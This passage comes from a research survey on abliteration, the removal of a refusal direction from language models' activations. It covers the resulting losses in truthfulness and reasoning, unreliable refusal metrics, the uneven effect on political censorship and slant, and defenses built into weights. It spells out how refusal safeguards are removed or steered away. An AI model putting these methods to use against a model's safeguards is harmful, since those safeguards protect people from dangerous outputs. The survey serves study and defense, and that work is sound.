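The claim that refusal has a single control is hard to test unless it is made more specific. Any process that leads a model to write a refusal must eventually make the words of a refusal more probable, so all such processes share that effect at the output. The claim is informative only if they also act through a shared quantity earlier in the computation, one that researchers can change without just blocking or forcing particular words.

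Even in this form, the claim isn't settled. Experiments that add directions mostly support it, but some refusals remain after removal, either because part of a shared signal survived or because separate mechanisms control those refusals. The independent directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues make it unlikely that the difference-in-means direction is itself the common control, but there could still be one later in the model.

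A decisive experiment would hold the shared component at the value it normally has on harmless requests throughout the model, then add only the part specific to one kind of refusal. If the model still refused, that part could cause refusal without the shared component, and the idea of a single control would be wrong. It would also be wrong if adding or removing one direction affected only safety refusals, and adding or removing another affected only refusals due to inability. If the specific parts changed only the model's explanation for refusing and never how often it refused, the case for a single control would be much stronger.

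## What a model loses when refusal is removed

An ideal edit would stop a model from refusing and change nothing else. Removing the refusal direction comes close to this in many models, but the direction is a difference between two sets of prompts, so it may contain information that the model uses for other things. A model could lose four things:

- Knowledge and reasoning, such as recalling facts and solving problems.
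- Coherence, meaning fluent text that stays on the subject.
- Truthfulness, which includes disputing a false claim in the user's question.
- Judgment on tasks that don't involve refusing, such as estimating a risk.

The best-established loss is a small drop in truthfulness. Losses in reasoning and coherence range from none to severe, depending on the model and the edit. There is little evidence on whether removing refusal affects judgment.

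### How a mixed direction could do damage

Suppose the first entry of an activation tracks refusal and the second carries information that the model needs for arithmetic. If the refusal direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$, it mixes the two. An arithmetic question produces the activation $(0, 5)$, whose component along the direction is 3. Removing that component gives

$$(0, 5) - 3\,(0.8, 0.6) = (-2.4, 3.2)$$

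The arithmetic signal falls from 5 to 3.2, which could cause mistakes in reasoning. The refusal entry also moves from 0 to −2.4, although the model would never have refused this question. If activations rarely take such values, later layers may process them poorly and the text may become less coherent.

The other two losses could arise in a similar way. If the model uses part of the direction to object to false premises, removing the direction makes the model accept them. If the direction partly represents danger, as Arditi and colleagues thought possible, an edited model may underestimate risks even when there is nothing to refuse.

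In *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, Cristofano (2026) compared refusal directions with directions for logic, coding and other abilities to see whether they overlap. In a small Qwen model, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.22 with the logic direction and 0.18 with the coding direction. Cristofano concludes that removing the refusal direction also removes part of these abilities.

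The similarities are too small to explain much damage by themselves. Removing a direction that has a similarity of 0.22 to the logic vector shortens that vector by only about 2.5%. Each ability's direction also came from only 20 to 30 short prompts, and unrelated directions can easily have similarities of this size if activations vary along only a few dimensions. Mixing is a plausible cause of the losses, but this evidence doesn't show how much it contributes.

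### Knowledge and reasoning

Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on all 13 of their models before and after editing the weights. The table covers the largest model in each family. Each cell gives the unedited model's score in percent, followed by the change in percentage points. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 (+0.1) | 51.5 (+0.2) | 32.0 (−0.7) | 47.1 (−2.4) |
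| Yi 34B | 74.9 (−1.4) | 64.9 (+0.7) | 65.0 (+0.5) | 55.4 (−3.5) |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 (+0.1) | 65.4 (−0.2) | 53.0 (+1.5) | 52.8 (−1.0) |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 (−0.1) | 71.8 (−0.3) | 91.2 (−0.4) | 61.8 (−2.3) |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 (−0.7) | 67.6 (−0.4) | 75.5 (+0.8) | 56.4 (−1.4) |

Apart from TruthfulQA, most of these changes are indistinguishable from noise. The main exception among the smaller models was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on the GSM8K mathematics problems and 2.0 on MMLU. The team left out the chat template, as a public leaderboard does, so the scores may not fully reflect how the models perform in conversation.

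Later work found larger losses in mathematics. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared abliteration tools on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Only three of the models had complete benchmark scores from before and after editing. One tool searches automatically over many possible edits, while the other two make a single pass. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent.

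| Model | Unedited | Search-based edit | First single-pass edit | Second single-pass edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

The search-based edit lowered Yi's score by 18.8 points on GSM8K but only 1.6 on MMLU. One possible reason is that a math problem takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong. If a model gets each of eight steps right 95% of the time, it solves 66% of the problems. At 92% per step, it solves only 51%. On questions that require recalling a single fact, the same decline would lower the score by only three points.

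Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap in the model. But the single-pass edits hardly changed Yi's score, so any overlap need not cause the loss. Those edits may have removed less refusal, and the paper's table doesn't rule this out, because it gives refusal rates only for the search-based tool. The 18.8-point drop is too large to be noise in the benchmark, but each edited model came from a single run, so the drop could reflect one unlucky search.

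Among the eight models in that table, those whose predictions on harmless prompts changed most also tended to refuse most often after the edit, so more complete removal of refusal does not by itself explain the larger side effects.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) removed either the refusal direction or, as a control, a random direction from six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. MMLU accuracy stayed within 2.1% of the unedited model's in every case.

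That result is reassuring about factual knowledge, but MMLU may not detect other damage. For Gemma 3 12B, every candidate direction the team tested changed the model's behavior on harmless prompts too much. They think the edit they used removed a lot of ordinary information along with refusal, yet this model's MMLU score also stayed within the 2.1% range.

The broadest test is Young's 2026 study of 42 edited versions of ten models from five release pairs. It used five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming. The average change in score ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9.

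Another set of edits in that study did far more damage. Some models rescale the outputs of their layers, which lets part of the refusal direction survive an ordinary edit. Young tried a version that corrects for this. On Gemma 4 31B, it lowered refusal by another 19.9 points, but it also lowered the model's score by 53.0 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 21.4 points on average across the five benchmarks. OLMo 2 32B lost 8.1 points on average.

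However, some edited models published by other people refused very little and stayed within a point of their original average scores. One version of Qwen3.8 27B, for example, refused 1.4% of harmful requests. Removing nearly all refusals can therefore lower one model's scores much more than another's. One improvement was that over-refusal fell significantly in 41 of the 42 main versions.

### Truthfulness

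TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested, by 3.2 points on average. Larger models lost less in every family, so the table above, which lists the largest models, shows each family's smallest loss. Yi 6B lost the most, at 5.9 points.

The team's explanation is that TruthfulQA covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, and safety training affects how a model answers questions on these subjects. Their example is a question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise. The edited model answered that there was no definitive proof, but then suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth.

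This explanation fits an earlier finding by Yang and colleagues (2023), who saw TruthfulQA scores drop after they removed safeguards by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning and removing the refusal direction are different methods with the same side effect, which suggests that the effect comes partly from losing refusal itself. The choice of direction also matters, since Llama 3 8B's score dropped less with the direction that Wollschläger and colleagues found using gradients.

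The UFO example also suggests that the edited model retains the knowledge that proof is lacking but is more likely to go along with the question, which gives the user a more misleading answer.

### Coherence

A common test of coherence is how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

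which is lower the more probable the model finds each token. On a large collection of web text, the edits of Arditi and colleagues changed this loss by between −0.017 and +0.027, so the models predicted the text about as well as before.

They also found that loss rose in every edited model, by 0.003 to 0.068, on replies that the unedited version had written to harmless instructions. The largest increase corresponds to about a 7% drop in the typical probability of a token. This test exaggerates the damage, because the replies consist of the original model's most probable tokens, and almost any change to the model makes them less probable.

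Other edits can increase the loss more. Cristofano removed a standard difference-in-means direction from five models and measured perplexity ($e^L$, where $L$ is the loss) on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose from 7.27 to 8.83 in the smallest Qwen model, which is an increase of about 0.2 in the loss, but hardly changed in a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model. Cristofano's procedure differs from Arditi and colleagues' in several ways, including that Arditi and colleagues screened candidate directions for side effects.

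Complete breakdown seems to be rare in transformers. In Young's 2026 study, at most 0.6% of the replies from any of the main edited models were empty, repetitive or made up mostly of unprintable characters. Marshall and colleagues did get fragments of digits and letters, but from a recurrent network.

### Judgment on other tasks

If the refusal direction partly represents danger or caution, removing it could change a model's decisions even on subjects it would never refuse to discuss. Young cites a study in which abliterated models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had not led to any refusals. A benchmark of facts or mathematics would not detect this change, because an optimistic answer needn't contain an error. The finding needs replication in other models and tasks before it can be considered a general consequence of removing refusal.

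Nguyen and colleagues studied whether models can judge their own earlier replies. In some conversations, they forced the model to start its reply to a harmful request with words chosen to make it comply. They then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Their measure is the difference between two rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{claims the reply} \mid \text{normal}) - P(\text{claims the reply} \mid \text{forced opening})$$

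A model that identifies the forced replies as unintended should have a high $\Delta$. For Qwen3 14B, $\Delta$ was 74.1 percentage points on the prompts where the forced opening had changed whether the model refused. Removing the refusal direction reduced $\Delta$ almost to zero, and it was also within 6 points of zero for the other five edited models.

This apparently serious loss of self-assessment has another possible explanation. An unedited model refuses the request when it replies normally and complies after the forced opening, so it judges two very different replies. An edited model often complies in both cases, so its judgments could become alike even if it can judge a reply as well as before.

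The effect was also only partly specific to the refusal direction. Removing random directions reduced $\Delta$ in the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and in Qwen3 14B it did so by about as much as removing the refusal direction. But in Gemma 3 27B, the average difference over the full set of prompts was 17.6 points after removing random directions, compared with 2.4 after removing the refusal direction.

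### Compliance without competence

A model that no longer refuses may still be unable to do what someone asks. After Arditi and colleagues edited Gemma 7B, it answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a mixture of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, roughly the recipe for a bath bomb. The reply contained no refusal phrase, but the judge correctly marked it safe.

Young cites two studies that measured the gap between compliance and ability. In one, removing a single direction raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In the other, abliterated coding models complied with requests to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded. Removing refusal gives a user access to abilities the model already has but does not add new ones.

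Researchers cannot easily tell whether a poor answer to a harmful request reflects an ability the model never had or one that the edit damaged, because the original model refused to answer. They can avoid this problem by training a model to refuse harmless questions with known answers, then getting past the refusal and checking the model's accuracy. Young reports that one such study found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 92%. That figure is the worst case among jailbreaks, so it does not show that weight edits cause losses that large.

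In Young's main comparison, a separate classifier found harmful content in only 75.1% of the replies that the judge had not labeled refusals.

### How reliable the refusal scores are

Phrase matching makes errors in both directions. It counts the bath bomb recipe as compliance and would do the same for a string of nonsense. It also counted one reply from an edited Qwen 72B as a refusal because the model began by saying it could not help with illegal activities, even though it then provided a harmful outline.

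The second kind of error seems to be common in edited models, which often answer the request but keep the disclaimers learned in safety training. Of 900 replies in Young's 2025 comparison, phrase matching classified 72.2% as non-refusals, while a trained classifier classified 95.7% that way. The difference came mainly from answers with disclaimers, which phrase matching counted as refusals.

Researchers often measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. With $p_o$ for the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ for the rate expected by chance, it is

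$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For example, two raters who each label 90% of replies as refusals would agree on 82% of replies by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only $0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44$.

Young cites earlier measurements of agreement with human labels. Kappa was 0.37 for phrase matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for fine-tuned judge models. WildGuard, which many refusal studies use, therefore disagrees with people fairly often.

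Editing a model can reduce the agreement between phrase matching and WildGuard. In the 2026 study, Young found that their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.73 on replies from unedited models but about 0.4 after editing. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all replies have the same label, but this probably doesn't explain the drop, since the labels were more evenly split after editing.

Over the first 100 tokens of each reply, phrase matching and WildGuard gave nearly the same average refusal rate across the 42 edited models, but their rates for individual models differed by an average of 7 points. Phrase matching on complete replies gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's because it counted disclaimers late in long answers as refusals. A difference of a few points between two edited models can therefore be due entirely to the scoring method.

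WildGuard and a second judge model agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.82, but they could both be making the same mistakes. No one has checked WildGuard against human labels on replies from edited models.

### Why the first token can mislead

Many studies and tools check for side effects by comparing the original and edited models' predictions for the first token of a reply to a harmless prompt. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

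$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence over a complete reply is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. None of these terms can be negative, so the divergence at the first token sets a minimum for the total but no maximum. Two models can be equally likely to start a solution with "The" and then solve the problem differently.

In Young's 2026 study, changes in benchmark scores had almost no correlation with first-token divergence but had a rank correlation of −0.48 with divergence over complete replies, so models whose complete replies had changed more tended to lose more. The two largest losses, including Gemma 4 31B's 53-point drop in programming, came from edits that stayed within the study's limit on first-token divergence.

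The search-based edits in Young's 2025 comparison also show that first-token divergence can be misleading. Of the three models with complete scores, Mistral 7B had the highest divergence, 0.317, but lost only 0.2 points on GSM8K. Yi had a divergence of 0.248 and lost 18.8 points. DeepSeek had the lowest divergence, 0.043, and lost 4.5 points.

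## Censorship and other trained behaviors

Developers train chat models to do more than decline harmful requests. Some models avoid political subjects, and others repeat a government's account of them. Whether removing a direction can undo such a behavior depends on what the model would say without it. The probability of an accurate reply is a product:

$$P(\text{accurate}) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{accurate} \mid \text{answers})$$

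Removing refusal makes a model answer more questions but doesn't make its answers more accurate. Suppose a model answers 20% of the questions on a subject, and 90% of its answers are accurate. It then answers 18% of all the questions accurately, and removing refusal could raise this to 90%. If the model lacks the facts or has learned a slanted account, perhaps only 10% of its answers are accurate. Removing refusal then raises the share of questions answered accurately from 2% to 10%, and most of the new answers are wrong.

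The experiments mostly fit this account. Removing a direction can reduce over-refusal and political refusals, but it usually has little effect on slanted answers and some stock replies.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is the simplest case, because the model usually knows the answer to the harmless question it refuses. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tried to remove over-refusal while keeping the refusal of harmful requests. They computed the usual difference-in-means direction $r$ between harmful and harmless requests, and a second direction $w$ between ordinary harmless requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python process.

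Removing $w$ from Llama 2 7B raised compliance on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of dangerous-sounding but harmless requests, from 14.8% to 100%. But compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 2.3% to 46.1%. This overlap makes sense if the ordinary refusal direction responds partly to dangerous-sounding subjects. The team therefore subtracted the part of $w$ that lies along $r$:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,(\hat{r} \cdot w)\,\hat{r}$$

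With $\lambda = 1$, $w'$ is at right angles to $r$, so removing it leaves an activation's component along $r$ unchanged, at least until later layers process the result. In Llama 2 7B, removing $w'$ raised compliance on OR-Bench-Hard to 65.6% but left compliance with harmful requests at 3.1%.

The table gives compliance rates in percent, before and after removing $w'$, for all five models tested.

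| Model | OR-Bench-Hard, before | OR-Bench-Hard, after | JailbreakBench, before | JailbreakBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9 | 74.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3 | 47.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 | 65.6 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5 | 26.7 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7 | 30.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The edit was selective, changing MMLU accuracy by less than one point in every model. It was also incomplete, since three of the five models still refused more than half of the harmless requests.

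Lowering $\lambda$ removes more over-refusal because $w'$ keeps more of its overlap with $r$. Asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused at $\lambda = 1$, complied with odd warnings at 0.8, and simply answered at 0.6. In most models, compliance with harmful requests also rose quickly as $\lambda$ fell. Llama 2 13B was the exception, which suggests that its two directions were better separated to begin with.

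### A vector for refusal and compliance

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) argues that political censorship can be seen as a kind of over-refusal. In its example, Qwen2.5 32B refuses a question that is sensitive in China but answers a comparable one about France.

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, use "censorship" for any trained limit on what a model will say, including harm refusal. Their method sorts prompts by how the model responds to them rather than by whether they are harmful. For each prompt $x$, they considered possible openings $s$ of the reply, each several tokens long, and computed

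$$\text{refusal}(x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x)\,f(s)$$

where $f(s)$ is 1 for a refusal, −1 for compliance and 0 if the opening is unclear. A model that refuses with probability 0.7, complies with probability 0.2 and is unclear otherwise gets a score of 0.5.

They then averaged the last-token activations of the prompts the model tended to refuse, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and did the same for the prompts it tended to answer. They subtracted the mean activation on uncertain prompts from each average and scaled the results to length one. The difference between the resulting vectors is the refusal-compliance vector. From the candidate vectors at different layers, they chose one that separated the prompts well and whose projections tracked the refusal scores.

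To steer a model, Cyberey and Evans first set the activation's component along the vector to its value on uncertain prompts, then add a positive or negative multiple of the vector. The affine edit of Marshall and colleagues is similar but uses harmless prompts as the reference point. When Cyberey and Evans applied only the first step, the refusal probability was around 0.5, as intended.

They tested eight chat models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters, extracting the vectors with 1,000 prompts from public collections of harmful and harmless prompts. Across the models, steering toward compliance lowered the average refusal probability on JailbreakBench from 0.66–0.97 to 0.02–0.16. Steering toward refusal raised it on Alpaca instructions from at most 0.03 to 0.47–1.00. These prompts test refusal of harmful requests, so the results confirm the earlier finding with a different extraction method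 but provide little evidence about political censorship.

### Thought suppression in DeepSeek-R1 models

Cyberey and Evans studied political censorship in three reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into Qwen2.5. They used 513 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable. The models often closed the reasoning section without writing anything in it when given the political prompts. The table gives percentages of replies.

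| Model size | Prompts | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Harmful | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5B | Political | 25.0 | 59.8 | 24.8 |
| 7B | Harmful | 23.0 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 7B | Political | 32.4 | 75.3 | 31.5 |
| 32B | Harmful | 25.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 32B | Political | 43.6 | 74.8 | 41.6 |

Cyberey and Evans use the term "thought suppression" for cases where a model skips its reasoning. The models did this in nearly every political refusal, but between a third and 44% of the political replies were answers given without reasoning. Those answers often followed the Chinese government's position. On harmful prompts, by contrast, the models usually reasoned before refusing.

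The skipping is easy to measure because it depends on one token. After the marker that opens the reasoning section, the model writes either a single line break and starts reasoning, or a double line break and skips the reasoning. Cyberey and Evans used the difference between the probabilities of these two tokens as a thought suppression score, which replaced the refusal score in extracting a second vector. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, activations of political prompts extended furthest along this vector, and subtracting it made the model more likely to reason.

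In one example, the original model refused to explain why the Tiananmen Square protests are taboo, while the steered model cited political suppression and government censorship. The refusal seems to have blocked an answer the model could have given. But Cyberey and Evans show only examples, so we don't know how often steering produces accurate answers.

Their example about Taiwanese independence is harder to interpret. The unsteered model upheld the One-China principle. With moderate steering it acknowledged the issue was complex, and with stronger steering it called Taiwan an independent nation. If the vector only unblocked an existing opinion, more steering shouldn't keep changing that opinion. The vector may therefore alter the model's stance as well as restore its reasoning.

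### Refusals that hide no accurate answer

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested whether replies became accurate after a political direction was removed. The direction was the difference in mean activations between 24 prompts on subjects sensitive in China and 24 matched controls. In four of five models, its cosine similarity with a harm refusal direction was close to zero at most layers. The fifth, GLM-4 9B, had a similarity of 0.93 in an early layer, but only 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political prompts. Political and harm refusals can therefore have quite different directions.

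Frank removed the political direction from four models and reports that this eliminated their political refusals, while removing control directions had little effect. Frank also claims that removal produces accurate answers in three of the four, but the data give this little support. In the test covering these models, accurate replies rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four. At most one of the 32 original replies was a refusal, so ending refusals could have made at most one more reply accurate.

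Removing the political direction from Qwen3 8B stopped its refusals but led it to fabricate answers. Of 96 replies, 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and another 20% gave the wrong date. Only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that in this model the direction also carries factual knowledge, so removing it removes that knowledge too.

The strength of the edit may be partly responsible. Frank used

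$$x' = x - \alpha\,(\hat{v} \cdot x)\,\hat{v}$$

where $\alpha = 1$ removes the component along $\hat{v}$ exactly. Larger values overshoot. At $\alpha = 3$, for instance, a component of 5 becomes −10. Every strength tested on Qwen3 8B was above 1, so the edits reversed the component instead of erasing it. Still, editing the harm refusal direction in this model produced no wrong events, so overshooting along any direction is not enough to explain the errors.

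Newer Qwen models refuse fewer political questions, so there are fewer refusals to remove. Frank asked each model 16 questions in Chinese and had Gemini rate the slant of its answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda). Qwen3 8B refused four questions, and its answers averaged 4.83. Two Qwen3.5 models refused none and averaged 5.00. The samples are small and the scores come from a single judge, but the results show how someone who counts only refusals could mistake a heavily slanted model for an uncensored one.

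A model that gives a slanted answer may still have the facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as Falun Gong. The models often answered falsely but sometimes correctly, so they had at least some of the relevant knowledge. The team tried many ways of drawing out this knowledge, including abliteration.

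The most reliable methods were removing the chat template, showing the model examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it on honesty about unrelated subjects. No method eliminated the false answers. Casademunt and colleagues expect that abliteration would have done much better on questions the models always refuse, but they deliberately did not favor such questions. Their results suggest that a model can learn to give a false answer while still retaining the correct one, and that removing refusal is not enough to undo this.

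### Suppressed facts in base models

Censorship could also begin in pretraining, before a model learns to refuse. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, tested this possibility with 31 facts on political subjects. Each true statement had several false alternatives, often written to match the Chinese government's narrative. With $T$ for the true statement, $F_i$ for the false ones and $c$ for a short heading that precedes them, the margin is

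$$m = \log P(T \mid c) - \max_i \log P(F_i \mid c)$$

A positive margin means the model assigns a higher probability to the true statement than to any of the false ones. The table gives the margins for Qwen3 8B Base, rounded to one decimal place.

| Subject | Neutral | Pointed | Accusatory | Provocative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen | +18.0 | +6.9 | +12.2 | −17.6 |
| Xinjiang | +6.9 | +9.1 | −12.6 | −1.0 |
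| Religious freedom | +4.7 | −1.6 | −9.4 | −10.2 |
| Hong Kong | +4.5 | −4.2 | −1.9 | – |
| Taiwan | +3.6 | −7.3 | −8.5 | +2.1 |
| Xi Jinping | +2.9 | −13.4 | +10.8 | – |
| Internet censorship | +0.5 | −1.9 | −10.1 | −5.9 |
| Tibet | +0.3 | −8.5 | – | – |
| Covid | −9.8 | −9.9 | +1.3 | – |

The model preferred the true statement for eight of the nine neutral facts but only six of the other 22. Sanchez concludes that the model has the knowledge and suppresses it when the framing becomes more hostile.

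This conclusion is doubtful because the columns contain different facts. The neutral Tiananmen item states that the government used the military against protesters, while the provocative one states that China censors discussion of the massacre. A model could have learned the first fact without the second. The margin also sums log-probabilities over every token, which penalizes longer statements regardless of what the model has learned.

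If the negative margins reflect censorship, ordinary refusal training can't be the cause, because this is a base model. Its pretraining text may have been slanted or incomplete, or may have included chat data with censored answers. If the text was slanted or incomplete, the model would have learned the slant along with the subject, and there might be no separate block to remove. The positive margins on neutral facts suggest that pretraining didn't exclude these subjects entirely.

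Sanchez also tried steering vectors at five layers and six strengths, and none of the 30 settings recovered any of the five facts tested. However, the facts were statements about subjects such as content moderation and financial fraud, not the political facts from the table, and the model was the smaller Qwen3 4B Base. The failure is consistent with there being no block to remove, but a poorly estimated vector would fail too.

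A small trained network added after the last layer did better. It corrected all 15 facts it was trained on and between 11% and 39% of the 16 others, depending on the model and the network's design. Sanchez compares the result on the other facts with a baseline of 6.5%, but the unmodified 8B model preferred the truth for 45% of the full set. The 6.5% and 45% figures may come from different ways of computing the output. Until this discrepancy is resolved, it is unclear whether the network recovered suppressed knowledge or mainly memorized its training facts.

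### Bias that depends on the script

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) is the most direct test of whether abliteration removes slant. Ko compared Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with their abliterated versions. The main test used 16 pairs of statements about Taiwan's status, written in English, in the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. Ko converted the characters without changing the words.

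One statement in each pair agrees with Taiwan's constitution and actual government, and the other gives the position of the People's Republic of China (PRC). For each pair, Ko subtracts the model's probability of saying "yes" to the PRC statement from its probability of saying "yes" to the Taiwan statement. The average over all pairs ranges from −1 (full agreement with the PRC statements) to +1 (full agreement with the Taiwan statements).

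| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

Abliteration barely changed the gap between the two scripts in either model, though in Qwen the gap grew slightly. Statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed almost no gap, so the gap doesn't arise simply because the models understand Simplified Chinese less well.

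Abliteration eliminated Qwen's refusals. The original model refused 23 of 27 open questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the edited model refused none. Abliteration also moved Qwen's scores away from the PRC position. In Chinese, this was mainly because the model said "yes" less often to PRC statements. Its open answers also used less scripted language. The number calling Taiwan an "inalienable" or "integral" part of China fell from 166 to 115 out of 243. But the edited model still said "yes" to the statement that Taiwan is part of the PRC with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. It also still used official Chinese names for the events of 1989 without attributing them.

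Bolt's stance barely changed, but the model became more likely to say "yes" to statements on both sides. Its probability of saying that Taiwan is part of the PRC rose from 0.42 to 0.60 on one question in Traditional Chinese. The paired statements suggest that this rise came mostly from a general tendency to agree, rather than from a hidden pro-PRC opinion that abliteration had exposed.

Removing the refusal direction had no effect on another of Bolt's trained behaviors. When asked in Chinese whether they supported Taiwanese independence, both the original and edited versions usually replied only that they were language models trained by NVIDIA researchers, which avoids the question just as a refusal does.

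The script gap probably comes from the models' training text. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that Simplified documents mentioning Taiwan used terms typical of the PRC's framing 3.7 times as often as Traditional ones did. The sample isn't either model's training data, so the evidence is indirect.

Ko tried to close the gap in the abliterated Bolt by adding a direction pointing from Simplified to Traditional activations. The direction reliably distinguished the two scripts on new statements, but adding it changed scores by at most 0.03 at strengths that left the model working normally. A different vector, based on the contrast between "yes" and "no" answers on each side, raised scores on eight new pairs by 0.04 to 0.06, and reversing it lowered them by 0.07 to 0.11.

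These results come from two heavily compressed models, each with one edit. Bolt refused only one of 243 open questions before its edit, and the edit only partly removed the direction from some matrices, so Bolt's results provide little evidence of what full removal would do. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and acknowledges that he chose the reference position himself.

A four-sentence system prompt had a much larger effect than any of the vectors. It told the abliterated Qwen to treat Taiwan as a sovereign state and to present Beijing's claims only as claims. Scores rose to between +0.93 and +0.97, and the script gap almost vanished. Because the prompt supplied the answers to the test, this result shows that Qwen follows instructions on the subject. Ko expects a prompt asserting the opposite to work equally well.

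## Making refusal survive removal of the direction

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't update every copy or cut off the people who misuse one. Any defense against removal of the refusal direction therefore has to be built into the weights before release. The defended model should still refuse harmful requests after someone estimates a direction from its activations and removes it, and it should answer harmless requests as well as it did before the defense. Some newer models keep part of their refusal without special hardening, but this section covers methods that change a model specifically to preserve refusal.

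### The attacker and the score

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has the weights, sets of harmful and harmless prompts, and unlimited computing time. The attacker can choose where and how strongly to edit the model. The defender trains the model once, before release, and never sees the attacker's prompts. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) also assumes that the attacker knows which defense the developer used but doesn't have the undefended weights. A defense added to a model that is already public achieves little, because anyone can edit the earlier version instead.

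Both teams leave out attackers who fine-tune the model. Brugere and colleagues tested this kind of attack with 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model scored 0.727 afterward, and the seven defended versions scored between 0.705 and 0.790. These defenses can hinder the attack that takes the least effort, but they don't protect open weights in general.

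A low harm score can also be misleading. A model that writes gibberish, dodges every question or refuses everything will get one, because none of its replies help with anything harmful. Brugere and colleagues therefore combine harm with measures of whether the model still works:

$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

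Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. Taking the minimum prevents a high score on one measure from offsetting a low score on another.

Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave safely while its activations are perturbed. On Llama 3.2 1B, it reduced average harm under attack from 0.60 to 0.003, but the model refused about 87% of harmless requests and its MMLU accuracy fell from 46.7% to 30.9%. Multiplying its safety, the share of harmless requests it did not refuse, and the share of MMLU accuracy it kept gives a composite score of $0.997 \times 0.132 \times 0.66 = 0.087$, lower than the undefended model's 0.376.

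### Training refusal while the direction is missing

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, first applied four kinds of prompt-based jailbreak to HarmBench requests in three models and measured how each successful jailbreak moved the activations. On average, all four kinds moved the activations against the refusal direction. Restoring the component along the direction to its usual value for harmful requests made the jailbreaks largely ineffective. This extends Arditi and colleagues' finding from one suffix to several methods, though Chua and colleagues later found jailbreaks that left the direction active in Qwen2.5 7B.

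The usual way to harden a model against such changes is adversarial training, which looks for the most damaging change to the activations and trains the model to behave well despite it. Let $H_x$ be the activations for a harmful request $x$, and let $z$ measure how strongly the model prefers a refusal $y_r$ to a compliant reply $y_c$. The objective is

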